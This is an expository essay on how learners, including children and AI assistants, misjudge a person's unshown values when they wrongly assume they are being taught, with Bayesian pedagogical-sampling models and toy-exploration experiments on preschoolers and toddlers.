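# What learners miss about human values when they assume they are being taught

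## Teaching, acting, and the values a person does not show

People learn a great deal about what others want by watching them. Children learn to use tools, name things and follow household rules this way. Engineers have tried to give machines the same ability, because writing down everything a person wants a machine to respect is hard, and letting the machine watch is often easier. What a child or machine learns depends a lot on what it believes the person is trying to do. Someone getting a job done behaves differently from someone showing how to do it, and a learner who mistakes one for the other can draw the wrong conclusions about whatever the person left out.

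Suppose a household assistant, human or robot, spends part of its first week watching the owner tidy the kitchen. The owner stacks the plates, wipes the table, and recycles the junk mail and old receipts. A few days later the assistant tidies alone, finds a bundle of old family letters, and recycles them with the other paper. The owner wanted to keep the letters, but the assistant had no chance to learn this because there were none on the table the day it watched. The tidying was a demonstration, which here means any behavior a learner observes and learns from, whether or not the person meant to teach. The wish to keep the letters was an unshown value, which is something a person cares about but doesn't reveal in their demonstrations or instructions.

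How the assistant should interpret the missing letters depends on why it thinks the owner was tidying. If the owner was just clearing up, the letters were absent by chance. But if the owner was giving a lesson, their absence looks deliberate, because a good teacher who cared about old letters would have fetched a few and put them safely aside. The assistant would then infer that old letters can presumably be thrown out with the paper. That inference rests on the teaching assumption, the belief that a knowledgeable, helpful person chose the evidence in order to teach. It is sensible when the assumption is true, but when the assumption is false, the assistant confidently misjudges what the owner wants because it happened not to see any letters.

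People act differently when they are teaching than when they are only trying to get something done. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026), a 2016 paper newly posted online, uses the example of cooking a chicken. A cook who only wants dinner works as efficiently as hygiene allows, while a cook teaching a novice makes a point of washing their hands in full view, so that the novice learns that raw meat must not touch other food. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of making coffee. Brewing a cup quickly in front of a robot is a poor way to teach it, and the person would do better to show it where the spare coffee is and what to do when someone leaves the pot on the hot plate too long.

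*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of human and two kinds of learner. A literal human acts to get what they want without trying to inform an observer, while a pedagogic human chooses actions to inform a learner. A literal learner assumes the human is literal, and a pedagogic learner assumes the human is pedagogic. The question is what a pedagogic learner misses about people's values when those people were not teaching, or were teaching only part of what they care about, and whether widely used AI assistants make that mistake.

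### Beliefs, rewards and learning from behavior

Both fields use probabilities to describe how the learner draws conclusions. A prior probability is how likely the learner thinks something is before it sees the evidence, and a posterior probability is how likely it thinks it is afterwards. To get the posteriors using Bayes' rule, the learner multiplies each possibility's prior by how probable the evidence would be if that possibility were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

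In an example from Milli and Dragan, a robot knows that walking on pavement is fine and must learn whether walking on grass is too, by watching a person who could take either route. If grass is forbidden, the person keeps to the pavement. If grass is allowed, a literal human is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic human always crosses the grass to signal that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts at even odds and sees the person take the pavement. A literal learner calculates that this was certain if grass is forbidden and had a one-in-two chance if it is allowed, so its probability that grass is allowed drops from one half to one third. A pedagogic learner infers that a teacher would have crossed the grass if that were allowed, so its probability drops to zero. Each conclusion is right if the learner's model of the person is right. But a pedagogic learner watching a literal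 human take the pavement rules out something that may well be true, and a literal learner watching a pedagogic human do so is less sure than it could be. Researchers call either mismatch between the learner's model and the person's actual behavior misspecification.

The person on the pavement had passed up the grass, which was some evidence even for a literal learner, but the owner in the kitchen had no letters within reach to pass up. An owner who treasures letters and an owner who does not would tidy in exactly the same way, so the evidence is equally probable in both cases and a literal learner's posterior stays at its prior. If the assistant's prior was that old paper is rubbish, it will throw the letters out even without assuming that it is being taught. Reading the owner literally protects the letters only when the prior leaves room for the possibility that they are treasured and the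 assistant acts on its doubt, for example by asking.

In machine learning, the usual way to represent what a person wants is a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes. A clean table might add a little to the score, and losing the letters might subtract more than any amount of tidying could add. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with such a rule and searches for behavior that scores well. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines inverse reinforcement learning as the problem of recovering a reward function from behavior that is already optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction for general readers, quotes the paper's reason for wanting the reward function and not just a copy of the behavior: it is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task." A robot that had copied the owner's arm movements would fail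 in a different kitchen, but one that knew what the owner wanted could tidy anywhere. Errors in the reward function transfer too, so a robot that scores old letters wrongly will do so in every room.

Many reward functions fit the same behavior. The owner's tidying is optimal for someone who loves old letters, someone who hates them, and someone who has never thought about them. Early methods picked one candidate by a rule of thumb. Bayesian versions, such as the one Ho and colleagues use, keep all the candidates and give each a posterior probability. They assume that people take better actions more often than worse ones but do not always take the best. With either approach, behavior alone cannot determine how a person values things the behavior did not involve.

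An example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows that a person's own best action can give a learner too little information, even when the learner interprets it correctly. A person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose that a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. Acting for herself, she makes two paperclips, which score 1.04 against 1.00 for one of each. The robot learns that she prefers paperclips, but not that she barely does. If it began by treating every strength of preference as equally likely, it then makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her, when 50 of each would have been worth 50. If she had been teaching, she would have given up 0.04 and made one of each. A robot that took this for her honest preference would have concluded that she was indifferent, and would have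 made 50 of each.

### Why a value goes unshown

The simplest reason a person doesn't show a value is that the situation never called for it, as with the letters. Efficient people show even less, because they go straight to what they want and avoid trouble on the way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a robot that watches an expert cross a map on which some places are worth more than others. The expert heads for the best place, and the robot learns where that is "but little else." Likewise, a competent coffee drinker never leaves the pot on the hot plate, so the robot never sees what they would do if it were left there. Some learners can fill such gaps by trying things out. Others have only a fixed record, and Sun and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* that these learners cannot explore behavior that is absent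 from the record, which limits how far they can improve on it.

People also leave some values unshown because they take them for granted. The owner would no more think of saying "keep my grandmother's letters" than "keep the cutlery." *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's statement of how its Claude models should behave, calls such things "background desiderata," implicit standards that a response should meet although the user never stated them. For example, a programmer who asks for help with some code would be annoyed to get it back in a different programming language. Anthropic adds that users might not mention these standards even if asked to spell out their final goals, so a general question such as "what matters to you?" may not reveal them. A specific question ("may I throw these out?") would, but the assistant has to suspect that there is something to ask about. Anthropic wants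 Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous and not to assume too much about what the user "really" wants, but a request that depends on a standard everyone takes for granted often doesn't look ambiguous.

People also hold values they have not noticed. The owner may sincerely say that all the old paper in the house can go, and not realize that some of it mattered until they see the empty drawer. In such cases a sincere instruction can mislead a learner, just as silence can. The standard mathematics largely leaves this out. In the model of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the human knows the reward function from the start and the robot does not. The function also never changes, so a person in the model can neither discover a value nor form a new one. This simplification is reasonable for paperclips, but much less so for family letters, or for what somebody wants from a career or a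 friendship.

These reasons matter differently to a learner who assumes it is being taught. A real teacher can stage a situation that never arose, for example by fetching a few letters. But a teacher who takes a value for granted will not think to stage a situation that shows it, and one who is unaware of the value cannot. So the teaching assumption can mislead a learner even when the person is trying to teach.

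### What AI assistants learn from

Today's AI assistants run on large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and produce text in reply. These models are not given a complete reward function for being helpful. Sun and van der Schaar describe the reward function as a missing piece that developers have to fill in with data from people, which comes in several forms.

Some training data consists of examples of good answers, which the model learns to imitate, and some consists of ratings. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it engages workers through outside platforms for tasks including "preference selection," which means choosing between answers. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists prompts and preference data for reinforcement learning, as well as chats and coding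 sessions from users who sent feedback, for instance with a thumbs button, or who otherwise agreed to let the company use their data. Ratings can also fail to show what a person values. If two answers treat something in the same way, a rater's choice between them carries no information about how the rater values it.

After training, an assistant still picks up information from its user, through the prompt and sometimes through a store of past conversations. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) describes how this store has changed in ChatGPT. The 2024 memory feature relied on strong cues, such as a user asking it to remember a trip to Singapore in July. Since 2025, a background process has also collected context from the chat history that nobody asked it to keep, and the 2026 version builds on that process. OpenAI says memory should also serve implicit preferences, so a user who mentions living near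 San Francisco should get local suggestions. Personal agents, which act for users through their accounts, have access to even more. According to Parvez's *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (2026), these two agents can access emails, logins and calendar entries.

Little of this is teaching in the full sense. Requests to remember something come close, as do examples written for training. A calendar entry is a note to oneself. A prompt does address the assistant, but its writer generally wants an answer and isn't trying to lay out everything they care about. An assistant that treated a year of someone's emails as a well-chosen course on their values would be making the kitchen mistake on a large scale. The existence of this data does not show whether language models draw that kind of inference.

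### Natural pedagogy

People often make it obvious when they are teaching rather than just doing something. Adults look at a child, call its name, and change their tone of voice before they demonstrate. Building on this, Csibra and Gergely (2009) propose in *Natural pedagogy* that human communication is specially adapted to pass on general knowledge, and that infants come prepared to receive it. This process is triggered by what they call ostensive signals, which make it clear that someone means to communicate, and to whom. The most obvious is direct gaze, and another is the sing-song speech adults use with babies. *Meaning as mentalization* (2024) adds a third, responding in turn to what the infant does.

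On this theory, infants notice such signals, expect the adult to be referring to something, and tend to take what follows as true of a whole kind of thing, not just the object at hand. In Csibra and Gergely's example, if I show you how to open a milk carton, you learn from that single demonstration how to open that kind of container. They suggest that the need for this shortcut arose when our ancestors began using tools to make other tools, because an onlooker could no longer work out from the movements alone which steps mattered or why. They acknowledge that the shortcut depends on the demonstrator's goodwill.

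*The cultural evolution of teaching* (2023) disputes this theory. Following the psychologist Cecilia Heyes, it concludes that the evidence for an inborn package of this kind is not sound, and proposes instead that infants are receptive to teaching because of social dispositions that serve many other purposes. An older objection from anthropology is that teaching children is largely a Western habit. Csibra and Gergely reply that this objection takes schooling and verbal explanation as the standard for teaching. They cite a monograph on Kpelle children that denies that parents teach directly but records many cases of demonstration, training and feedback. They argue persuasively that demonstration is widespread, but this does not show that receptiveness to it is inborn. The dispute over origins matters less than it might seem for values a person does not show, because a learner can wrongly assume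 it is being taught whether the tendency to assume so is inborn or learned.

A more important limit is that natural pedagogy is mainly about how a learner uses what someone shows them. A child who watches an adult open the carton, after the adult has looked at the child and spoken, may fairly conclude that other cartons open the same way. The child can also conclude that there is no other way to open one, or that a new toy does nothing beyond what the adult demonstrated, but only if the child believes the adult would have shown anything else there was to show.

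## Theory: what a learner infers from what a teacher leaves out

*A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) expresses the inference from what a teacher leaves out as two equations, one for the learner and one for the teacher. *The double-edged sword of pedagogy* (Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues, 2011) used them to predict how much preschoolers would explore a new toy after a lesson, and the children behaved much as predicted. The equations apply equally well to a person's values, and they show what must be true for silence about a value to be a reason to doubt that the person holds it.

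### The model

The learner starts with a set of hypotheses, such as the different things a toy might do, and gives each a prior probability. When it sees a demonstration, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. The likelihood of the demonstration under each hypothesis depends on how the learner thinks the demonstration was selected. This belief about selection is called a sampling assumption, and the literature distinguishes three main ones.

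In weak sampling, the choice of example does not depend on the truth. Shafto and colleagues imagine a speaker who has the word "cat" in mind, picks a random object in the room, such as a desk, and says whether it is a cat. In strong sampling, the speaker picks at random from only the cats. Strong sampling favors narrow meanings. Suppose the room contains two cats and eight dogs, and the speaker applies an unfamiliar word to one of the cats. If the word means "cat," the chance of picking that cat was one in two, but if it means "animal," the chance was one in ten. In pedagogical sampling, the speaker picks the examples that will best help the listener work out the meaning. The teaching assumption is the belief that pedagogical sampling produced the evidence.

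For a hypothesis h and a demonstration d, the model of teaching is:

L(h | d) ∝ T(d | h) × P(h)

T(d | h) ∝ L(h | d)^α

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to." The first line applies Bayes' rule to the learner, whose belief in h after seeing d depends on the prior, P(h), and on how likely a teacher would be to choose d if h were true. The second line describes the teacher, who favors demonstrations that would give the learner more belief in the truth. The exponent α sets the strength of this preference. When α is zero, the teacher picks at random among the demonstrations that fit the truth, and as α grows, the teacher comes to use only the best one. Shafto and colleagues set α to 1 throughout, so the teacher is twice as likely to choose a demonstration that would give the learner twice as much belief in the truth.

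The equations are circular, because the teacher's choice depends on what the learner will conclude, and the learner's conclusion depends on what the teacher would choose. One way to solve them is to start with what a learner would conclude without a teacher, work out which demonstrations a teacher would then choose, update the learner's conclusions, and repeat until they stop changing. Shafto and colleagues don't claim that people do all this in their heads. In two of their experiments, adults who learned from a teacher's examples showed four of the seven effects the model predicted. Adults who had first played the teacher themselves showed all seven, possibly because they remembered which examples a teacher would use rather than having to work them out.

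This idea differs from natural pedagogy but is compatible with it. Shafto and colleagues interpret Csibra and Gergely's proposal, that children expect a lesson to be about a whole kind of thing, as a claim about the learner's prior. Their own model is about the likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be under each hypothesis, and only the likelihood lets a learner infer anything from what a teacher leaves out.

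### A toy with two functions

Suppose a toy has function A (it squeaks), function B (it lights up), or both, and the learner gives each possibility a prior of 1/3. A demonstration shows only functions that work, so someone whose toy does both can show A alone, B alone, or the two together. The learner sees A alone, which rules out "B only," and has to decide how likely it is that the toy does both.

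Suppose first that the sampling is weak, meaning that the person knew nothing about the toy and chose at random whether to press A's button, B's button, or both. They had a 1/3 chance of pressing only A's, whether or not B's worked. The evidence therefore fits "A only" and "both" equally well, and each has a probability of 1/2.

Now suppose the person knew which functions worked and picked a demonstration of them at random, which is called strong sampling. If only A works, there was one possible demonstration. If both work, there were three, so the chance of showing A alone was 1/3. The probability that both work is then 1/3 divided by (1 + 1/3), which is 1/4.

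A teacher considers what the learner will conclude. If the toy does both A and B, showing either one alone would lead a weak-sampling learner to give "both" a probability of 1/2, and showing the two together would make the learner certain. The teacher chooses in proportion to these probabilities, showing A alone with probability 1/4, B alone with probability 1/4, and both with probability 1/2. If the toy only does A, the teacher can only show A. A learner who understands this and sees A alone gives "both" a probability of (1/4) / (1 + 1/4) = 1/5.

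The teacher can anticipate that too. If the toy does both, showing A alone would now lead the learner to assign only a 1/5 probability to "both", so the teacher would show A alone one time in seven. After seeing A alone, the learner then lowers the probability of "both" to 1/8. Further rounds of this reasoning lower it to 1/11, then 1/14, and so on toward zero.

| How the learner thinks the demonstration was chosen | Chance of seeing A alone if only A works | Chance of seeing A alone if both work | Resulting probability of "both" |
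|---|---|---|---|
| Weak sampling | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Strong sampling | 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Teacher, first round | 1 | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| Teacher, second round | 1 | 1/7 | 1/8 |

The starting point changes the intermediate values, but they approach zero either way. Bonawitz and colleagues start from weak sampling, because a person exploring a new toy without a teacher would try things without knowing which ones work. Shafto and colleagues' general rule is to start from strong sampling when the learner can see only positive examples, which here would give 1/4, then 1/7, then 1/10.

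The prior matters more. Suppose the learner starts by giving "both" a probability of 1/2 and each single function 1/4. Under weak sampling, seeing A alone would raise "both" to 2/3. One round of reasoning about a teacher would lower it to 4/11, and further rounds would bring it down towards a limit of 1/4. A learner who already expects both functions will largely go on believing in them after a partial lesson, so a teacher with α at 1 still gives partial lessons fairly often, and the learner can't infer too much from one. A teacher who always gave the best possible lesson would never show A alone if both worked, so a learner who assumed such a teacher would rule B out after seeing A alone, however likely B had seemed beforehand.

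*Learning from others*, by Shafto, Goodman and Frank, gives a very similar example. Tim's toy may have no functions, one or two, and Tim makes it squeak and then stops. Without a teacher, the learner gives "one function" a probability of 0.5. If Tim is teaching, which makes him a pedagogic human, this probability rises to 0.69 after one round and eventually to 1. If he instead announces that he loves squeaking and is going to squeak his toy, he is a literal human, and the probability stays at 0.5 because he would have done the same thing whether or not the toy also lit up.

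### Two values in place of two functions

Suppose the owner of the kitchen cares about a clear table, about keeping her old letters, or about both, and the assistant gives each possibility a prior of 1/3. It watches her clear the table and sees nothing to do with letters. The probability it should now give "both" depends on how it explains her behavior. If chance determined what was on the table, the probability is 1/2. If someone had asked her to show some of what she cares about, and she had picked at random, it is 1/4. If she was giving a lesson, it is 1/5, or 1/8 with another round of mutual reasoning.

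The gap widens as the assistant watches for longer. Suppose it sees her clear the table on three separate days, again with no letters in sight. If chance decided what was on the table, the probability of "both" stays at 1/2. If she picked at random each day from everything she cares about, it drops to 1/28. If she chose each day's lesson separately, as in the first round of teaching, it drops to 1/65. An assistant that wrongly assumes it is being taught can therefore grow more confident in its mistake with more data.

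The mistake also affects whether the assistant checks. Suppose a question would cause the owner one unit of bother, and throwing out letters she wanted would cause six. If the assistant assigns a probability of 1/2 to her wanting the letters, throwing them out without asking has an expected bother of three units, so it should ask. At 1/8, the expected bother is three quarters of a unit, so asking no longer seems worthwhile, even though her answer would have corrected the mistake.

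### No evidence, and evidence of absence

If a learner has no evidence about a value, it should leave the probability of that value unchanged. But a learner that assumes it is being taught is more likely to treat the teacher's silence as evidence against the value.

Under weak sampling, not showing B has no effect on the learner's belief about B, although the toy example obscures this slightly. Before the demonstration, the learner thought B worked with probability 2/3, because two of the three possibilities included it. Afterward, the probability fell to 1/2 because the learner already knew that the toy did something, and once the learner had seen A work, B was no longer needed to explain that. If we added a fourth possibility, that the toy does nothing, and made all four equally likely, the probability that B works would be 1/2 both before and after the demonstration.

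Silence is evidence against something only if silence would be less likely were that thing true. In the table, a learner under weak sampling was just as likely to see A alone when both functions worked as when only A did. Under strong sampling, seeing A alone was a third as likely when both worked, and with a teacher it was a quarter and then a seventh as likely. *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) applies the same kind of analysis to the motto that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. The motto is right about the letters if they were missing by chance, but not if the owner would have fetched them.

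Hsu, Horng and colleagues (2017), in *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, describe two conclusions people can draw when something has not happened: that it is possible but has not occurred yet, or that it never occurs. Their analysis predicts that the less an absence was expected, the more it should count as evidence. Not seeing letters on a breakfast table means little because nobody expects them there, but not seeing any in a box labeled "things to keep" would mean more. Philosophers have reached a similar condition. According to *Knowing from not knowing*, which builds on work by Sanford Goldberg, reasoning from ignorance is sound when one would have known if the conclusion were false. The assistant would therefore have to ask whether it would know by now if the owner treasured her letters.

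An absence can be informative even when nobody is teaching. Strong sampling already lowers "both" from 1/2 to 1/4, which is most of the drop in this small example. Ordinary purposeful action can also make an absence informative. In another example from *Learning from others*, Bob knows how his box works, wants its light on, and presses two buttons at once. The learner considers three possibilities: the first button works the light, the second does, or it takes both together. From the physical evidence alone, each has a probability of 1/3. But if one button were enough, Bob might have pressed only that one, so his pressing both raises "it takes both" to 1/2. If he is teaching, it rises to 0.67 after one round and then toward 1. Bob could have pressed just one button, but the owner in the kitchen had no letters to deal with, so only an assumption about how she selected what the assistant saw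 could make their absence count against them.

### What the inference requires

A learner who correctly assumes they are being taught needs much less evidence. Shafto and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which one player has a rectangle in mind and shows the other some points, saying whether each is inside it. If the points are chosen at random, the learner can be certain of the rectangle only once they have seen six particular points, two inside and four outside. A teacher can make a strong guess possible with just two points inside, by putting them in opposite corners so that the learner draws the tightest rectangle around them. The learner then rules out everything beyond the corners, although the teacher has shown no points there.

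That shortcut works only if the teacher knows everything relevant, is helpful, and is free to show it all. Bonawitz and colleagues point out that if the adult is ignorant or gets interrupted, the child should not infer that nothing else is there, even if the adult looked at the child and spoke as a teacher would. A person showing their own values meets some of these conditions more fully than the rest.

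When people interpret what a speaker leaves out, they already depend on the speaker knowing everything relevant. If someone says that some of the apples are red, listeners tend to conclude that not all of them are. In *Knowledge and Implicature*, Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013) model this as the same kind of inference, in which the listener assumes that the speaker chose the words well. In their experiment, listeners drew the "not all" conclusion more strongly when they knew that the speaker had seen every object than when the speaker had seen only some.

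People may not have noticed all of their own values, and they cannot go through the full set as they could press every button on a toy. Bonawitz and colleagues add that even a teacher who knows all the functions built into a toy cannot know what else a child might discover by playing with it. A person's values can be open-ended in the same way, since a new job or child can give them things to care about that nobody could have listed beforehand.

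The teacher also has to know what the learner already believes, because the best lesson depends on it. An owner who assumes that any assistant would keep old letters has no reason to mention them in a lesson, so an assistant that didn't share her starting point would be wrong to infer anything from the omission. The problem is worse with lessons meant for somebody else. In the model, a bystander can learn from an overheard lesson as if it were their own, provided their starting beliefs are like those of the person being taught. An assistant that reads the owner's note to her sister doesn't meet that condition, because the sister knows all about the letters and the assistant doesn't.

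Helpfulness is probably the easiest condition to meet, since someone who wants an assistant to act well for them has good reason not to mislead it. But the model also requires the person to choose their behavior to answer the learner's question, and a kind person who is only trying to clear the table is not doing that. Someone who is teaching may also be teaching something narrower. A complete and sincere lesson on sorting the recycling may not cover everything the owner would hate to lose. People also keep some values private, or describe themselves as they would like to be.

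A learner can try to judge whether someone is helpful instead of assuming it. Shafto and colleagues suggest that the learner could estimate α from the examples a person gives. *Learning from others* describes research suggesting that children do something similar when they decide whom to believe. Four-year-olds' choices best fit a model in which they judge both what a person knows and what the person intends, while three-year-olds' choices fit judgments about knowledge alone.

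A teacher may know everything and want to share it, but still run out of time. Bonawitz and colleagues list time, motivation and the absence of other constraints among the things a teacher would need to show every function of their toy, which had four. A person has far more values than that, and many concern situations that are rare or that nobody would want to stage. The owner could fetch a few letters, but she can't reasonably start a fire to show what she would save first.

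*The Dog that Didn't Bark* (2023), a review of research on how people reason from samples, describes beliefs about what could and could not get into a sample as beliefs about its sampling frame. The frame of a kitchen lesson is whatever can happen in a kitchen in one morning. If a value could not have shown up there, its absence is no evidence against it, even when the teacher is knowledgeable and helpful.

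A person showing their own values will therefore often fail at least one condition, and the learner may not be able to tell which, but it can allow for the possibility. Suppose the assistant thinks it equally likely that the owner was teaching and that she would have cleared the table anyway. Using the first round of the teacher's reasoning, the probability that she clears only the table is 1 if that is all she cares about, and 5/8 (the average of 1/4 and 1) if she also cares about the letters. The assistant's probability that she cares about both is then 5/13, or about 0.38. Even if it assumes a perfect teacher, who would never leave out the letters if she cared about them, this probability drops only to 1/3. A longer record would not lower it further if the assistant treats the whole record as either lessons or ordinary life. The probability gets close to zero only if the assistant is almost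 certain that she was teaching.

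## Experiments on exploration: children shown one function of a toy

A child who believes that a teacher has shown everything a toy does has little reason to look for more. To test the theory, Bonawitz and colleagues built a toy with four hidden functions, showed preschoolers one of them, and left them to play. The theory predicts that children will try fewer things after being taught the function than after seeing it by accident.

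The toy was a board with colored plastic pipes on it. Pulling a yellow tube out of a purple one made a squeak. Pressing a small button hidden in one end of a blue tube lit up the other end. A yellow pad played musical notes, and two black tubes held mirrors in which children could see their faces reversed. Nothing else on the board did anything.

### A lesson, an interruption and an accident

The first experiment took place in a science museum, with 85 children between four and six years old. In the lesson group, the experimenter told each child, "I'm going to show you how my toy works," made the toy squeak, said that this was how it worked, and made it squeak again. The interrupted group saw and heard the same things, but immediately afterwards the experimenter said she had to go and write down something she had forgotten. With the accident group, she said she had just found the toy, pulled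 the tube as if by mistake, looked surprised, and tried it again. The final group saw no demonstration, and the experimenter only admired the toy with them for a couple of seconds.

She then told every child to play and "see if you can figure out how this toy works." From the videos, coders counted the kinds of action each child tried, so seven pulls on a tube counted as one kind, while one pull on the tube and one press of the light counted as two. They also counted how many of the other three functions each child found. The lesson group had 25 children and the other groups had 20 each.

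| Average per child | Lesson | Interrupted lesson | Accident | No demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds of play | 119 | 180 | 133 | 206 |
| Kinds of action | 4.00 | 5.30 | 5.90 | 6.15 |
| Kinds of action in the first minute | 3.16 | 3.75 | 4.90 | 4.15 |
| Share of play spent on the squeaker | 68% | 53% | 38% | – |
| Other functions found, out of three | 0.72 | 1.30 | 1.20 | 1.15 |

Children who had a lesson found 0.72 other functions on average, while the other groups found between 1.15 and 1.3. The taught children also stopped playing sooner, but that can't fully explain the difference, because they had already tried fewer kinds of action in the first minute.

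The lesson group more likely explored less because the lesson narrowed their play than because the accident or hasty exit made the toy more exciting for the other children. Children who saw no demonstration explored as widely as those who saw the accident or hasty exit, and they would probably have explored less if those events had encouraged exploration.

The interrupted group shows that the children were not just responding to an adult who looked at them and spoke like a teacher. Children in this group got the same eye contact and words as the lesson group, yet they found more of the toy's functions, as the theory predicts. However, they spent more of their time on the squeaker than the accident group did and tried slightly fewer kinds of action. The experimenter told them "This is how my toy works!" before she left, so perhaps some of them thought the lesson was over.

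On average, the taught children spent about a third of their playing time on things other than the squeaker and tried four kinds of action, although Bonawitz and colleagues write in their abstract that these children focused "almost exclusively" on the squeaker. A child who was certain that the toy only squeaked would have had no reason to look further, so most of them were probably not certain. The experimenter had also invited them to work out how the toy worked, which implied that she had not explained everything. The model predicted only that a lesson would reduce exploration, not by how much.

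The statistics also leave some room for doubt. Bonawitz and colleagues compared the lesson group with the other three groups combined. The difference was statistically significant on every measure, though only narrowly for the number of functions found. This does not show that the lesson group differed from each of the other groups. For instance, it played for only 13 seconds less than the accident group.

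### Overhearing a lesson

If children assume that a teacher chooses a lesson to suit the learner, it should matter who the lesson is for. Bonawitz and colleagues tested this in a second experiment, with the same toy and 64 children in four groups of 16. One group received the lesson directly. Another watched from about two meters away while the experimenter gave the lesson to a different child. A third watched her give it to their own parent. With the fourth group, she acted as a literal human. She walked about two meters away, said to herself, "I like to make my toy squeak," and made it squeak twice.

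| Average per child | Direct lesson | Lesson to another child | Lesson to a parent | Adult playing for herself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of action | 3.13 | 3.94 | 5.31 | 5.13 |
| Kinds of action in the first minute | 2.88 | 2.94 | 4.94 | 4.38 |
| Share of play spent on the squeaker | 52% | 60% | 37% | 36% |
| Other functions found, out of three | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.31 | 1.00 |

Children who overheard a lesson given to another child played almost as narrowly as children who were taught directly. Those who overheard a lesson given to a parent explored about as widely as the ones who had watched the experimenter amuse herself. Total playing time did not differ reliably between the groups this time, so the difference was in what the children did with the toy.

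The model predicts this if children assume that another preschooler, but not a parent, starts out with beliefs like their own. Bonawitz and colleagues say they can't tell what the children thought. The children might have believed that adults know more about toys than they do, or less, and either belief would make a parent's lesson a poor guide to what else a child could find. A teacher might also leave out functions that she thinks would bore an adult.

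A less interesting explanation is that the children paid more attention to an unfamiliar child than to their own parent. Bonawitz and colleagues can't rule this out, but they point out that both groups were equally likely to learn how to make the squeak. This is good evidence that the children watched the demonstration, but weaker evidence that they listened equally closely to the words that made it a lesson. Attention is less of a worry in the first experiment, where the lesson and the interrupted lesson were identical until the demonstration was over.

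The adult playing for herself is the closest counterpart to the owner tidying her kitchen. Children who watched her explored beyond the squeak and found twice as many other functions as children who received a direct lesson. They found only a quarter of a function more, on average, than children who overheard another child's lesson, which is too small a difference to make much of with 16 children per group. The counts of actions are more convincing, especially those from the first minute.

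### Repeating the experiment

Other researchers have since tried the toy task with varying success. In *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, Zsoldos and Király (2025) repeated the lesson and interruption conditions with Hungarian preschoolers. Children found an average of 0.72 other functions in the lesson condition and 1.34 in the interruption condition, although the planned test on this measure narrowly missed its threshold.

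In *Children's sensitivity to automatic behavior relates to pedagogical reasoning* (2025), Bass, Colantonio and colleagues, including Bonawitz, moved the task online. Each child watched one video of a teacher deliberately demonstrating a virtual toy and another of a different teacher accidentally setting off a function of a different toy. After each video, the child could click around that toy for up to 90 seconds. The deliberate demonstration did not have the expected effect. One possible reason is that a recorded teacher cannot see the child and may not seem to be choosing anything for them. Another is that each child played with two toys and may have learned from the first that such toys do more than the teacher shows.

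Children's exploration can depend on what an adult demonstrates as well as on what she says. For an undergraduate thesis, *Flexible Minds in Context*, Sebree (2026) tested 220 museum visitors aged three to seven. Some heard "This is how my toy works" and others "I wonder how this toy works." They then saw a light come on either at the press of a button or, more surprisingly, at the wave of a finger in the air. Children explored more after the surprising demonstration, and more still if they had also heard the "I wonder" wording.

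### Toddlers in two cultures

By the age of four, most American children have often been taught by adults and praised for repeating what they learned, so they may stick to what a teacher shows them out of habit. Shneidman, Gweon and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Learning From Others and Spontaneous Exploration* by studying children with less of that experience.

The researchers began with 77 American two-year-olds. The toy was a felt pyramid with one tab that beeped, another that buzzed, and two flaps that hid a mirror and an embroidered duck. The four groups were much the same as in the first experiment by Bonawitz and colleagues. Toddlers spent 66% of their playing time on the beeper after a full lesson about it, compared with 48% after an interrupted lesson and 47% after an accidental demonstration. Those who got the full lesson also tried fewer kinds of action than each of the other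 groups, including one that saw no demonstration. The researchers tested that last group about three years after the others, so children were not randomly assigned to it, but the toy and procedure were the same, and one person coded all the videos.

American two-year-olds may have had little schooling, but many have parents who teach them at home. Shneidman and colleagues therefore compared 30 toddlers from a large American city with 36 from five Yucatec Mayan villages in southeastern Mexico. Adults in these villages seldom give children lessons and expect them to learn mainly by watching what goes on around them. The Mayan mothers had spent an average of 5.6 years in school, and the American mothers 17.2. Almost none of the children in either group had been to preschool.

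The experimenter gave half the children a lesson, looking at the child and saying, "Look, this is what my toy does." With the others, her phone rang as she went to fetch the toy. She chatted to the caller and pressed the beeper twice without looking at the child.

The lesson narrowed play in both places. American toddlers tried 2.9 kinds of action after the lesson and 5.5 after the phone call, and Mayan toddlers tried 4.2 and 5.4. Both groups also spent more of their time on the beeper after the lesson. So children don't need school or frequent lessons to respond differently when an adult teaches them.

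It is harder to say whether American and Mayan children respond equally strongly. American children given the lesson tried 2.6 fewer kinds of action than those in the phone call group, while the gap for Mayan children was only 1.2. Shneidman and colleagues found no reliable difference between these two gaps, but with 15 to 19 children in each group they could easily have missed one. This experiment also had no group without a demonstration, so they infer from their first experiment that the lesson reduced exploration and the phone call didn't increase it.

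The phone call is also a less exact test than the adult who liked making her toy squeak. Someone who presses a tab while talking about something else may be fidgeting, and the child may have been following the conversation. The experiment shows that toddlers distinguish a lesson from distracted handling of a toy, but it is weaker evidence that they distinguish a lesson from someone purposefully getting what she wants.

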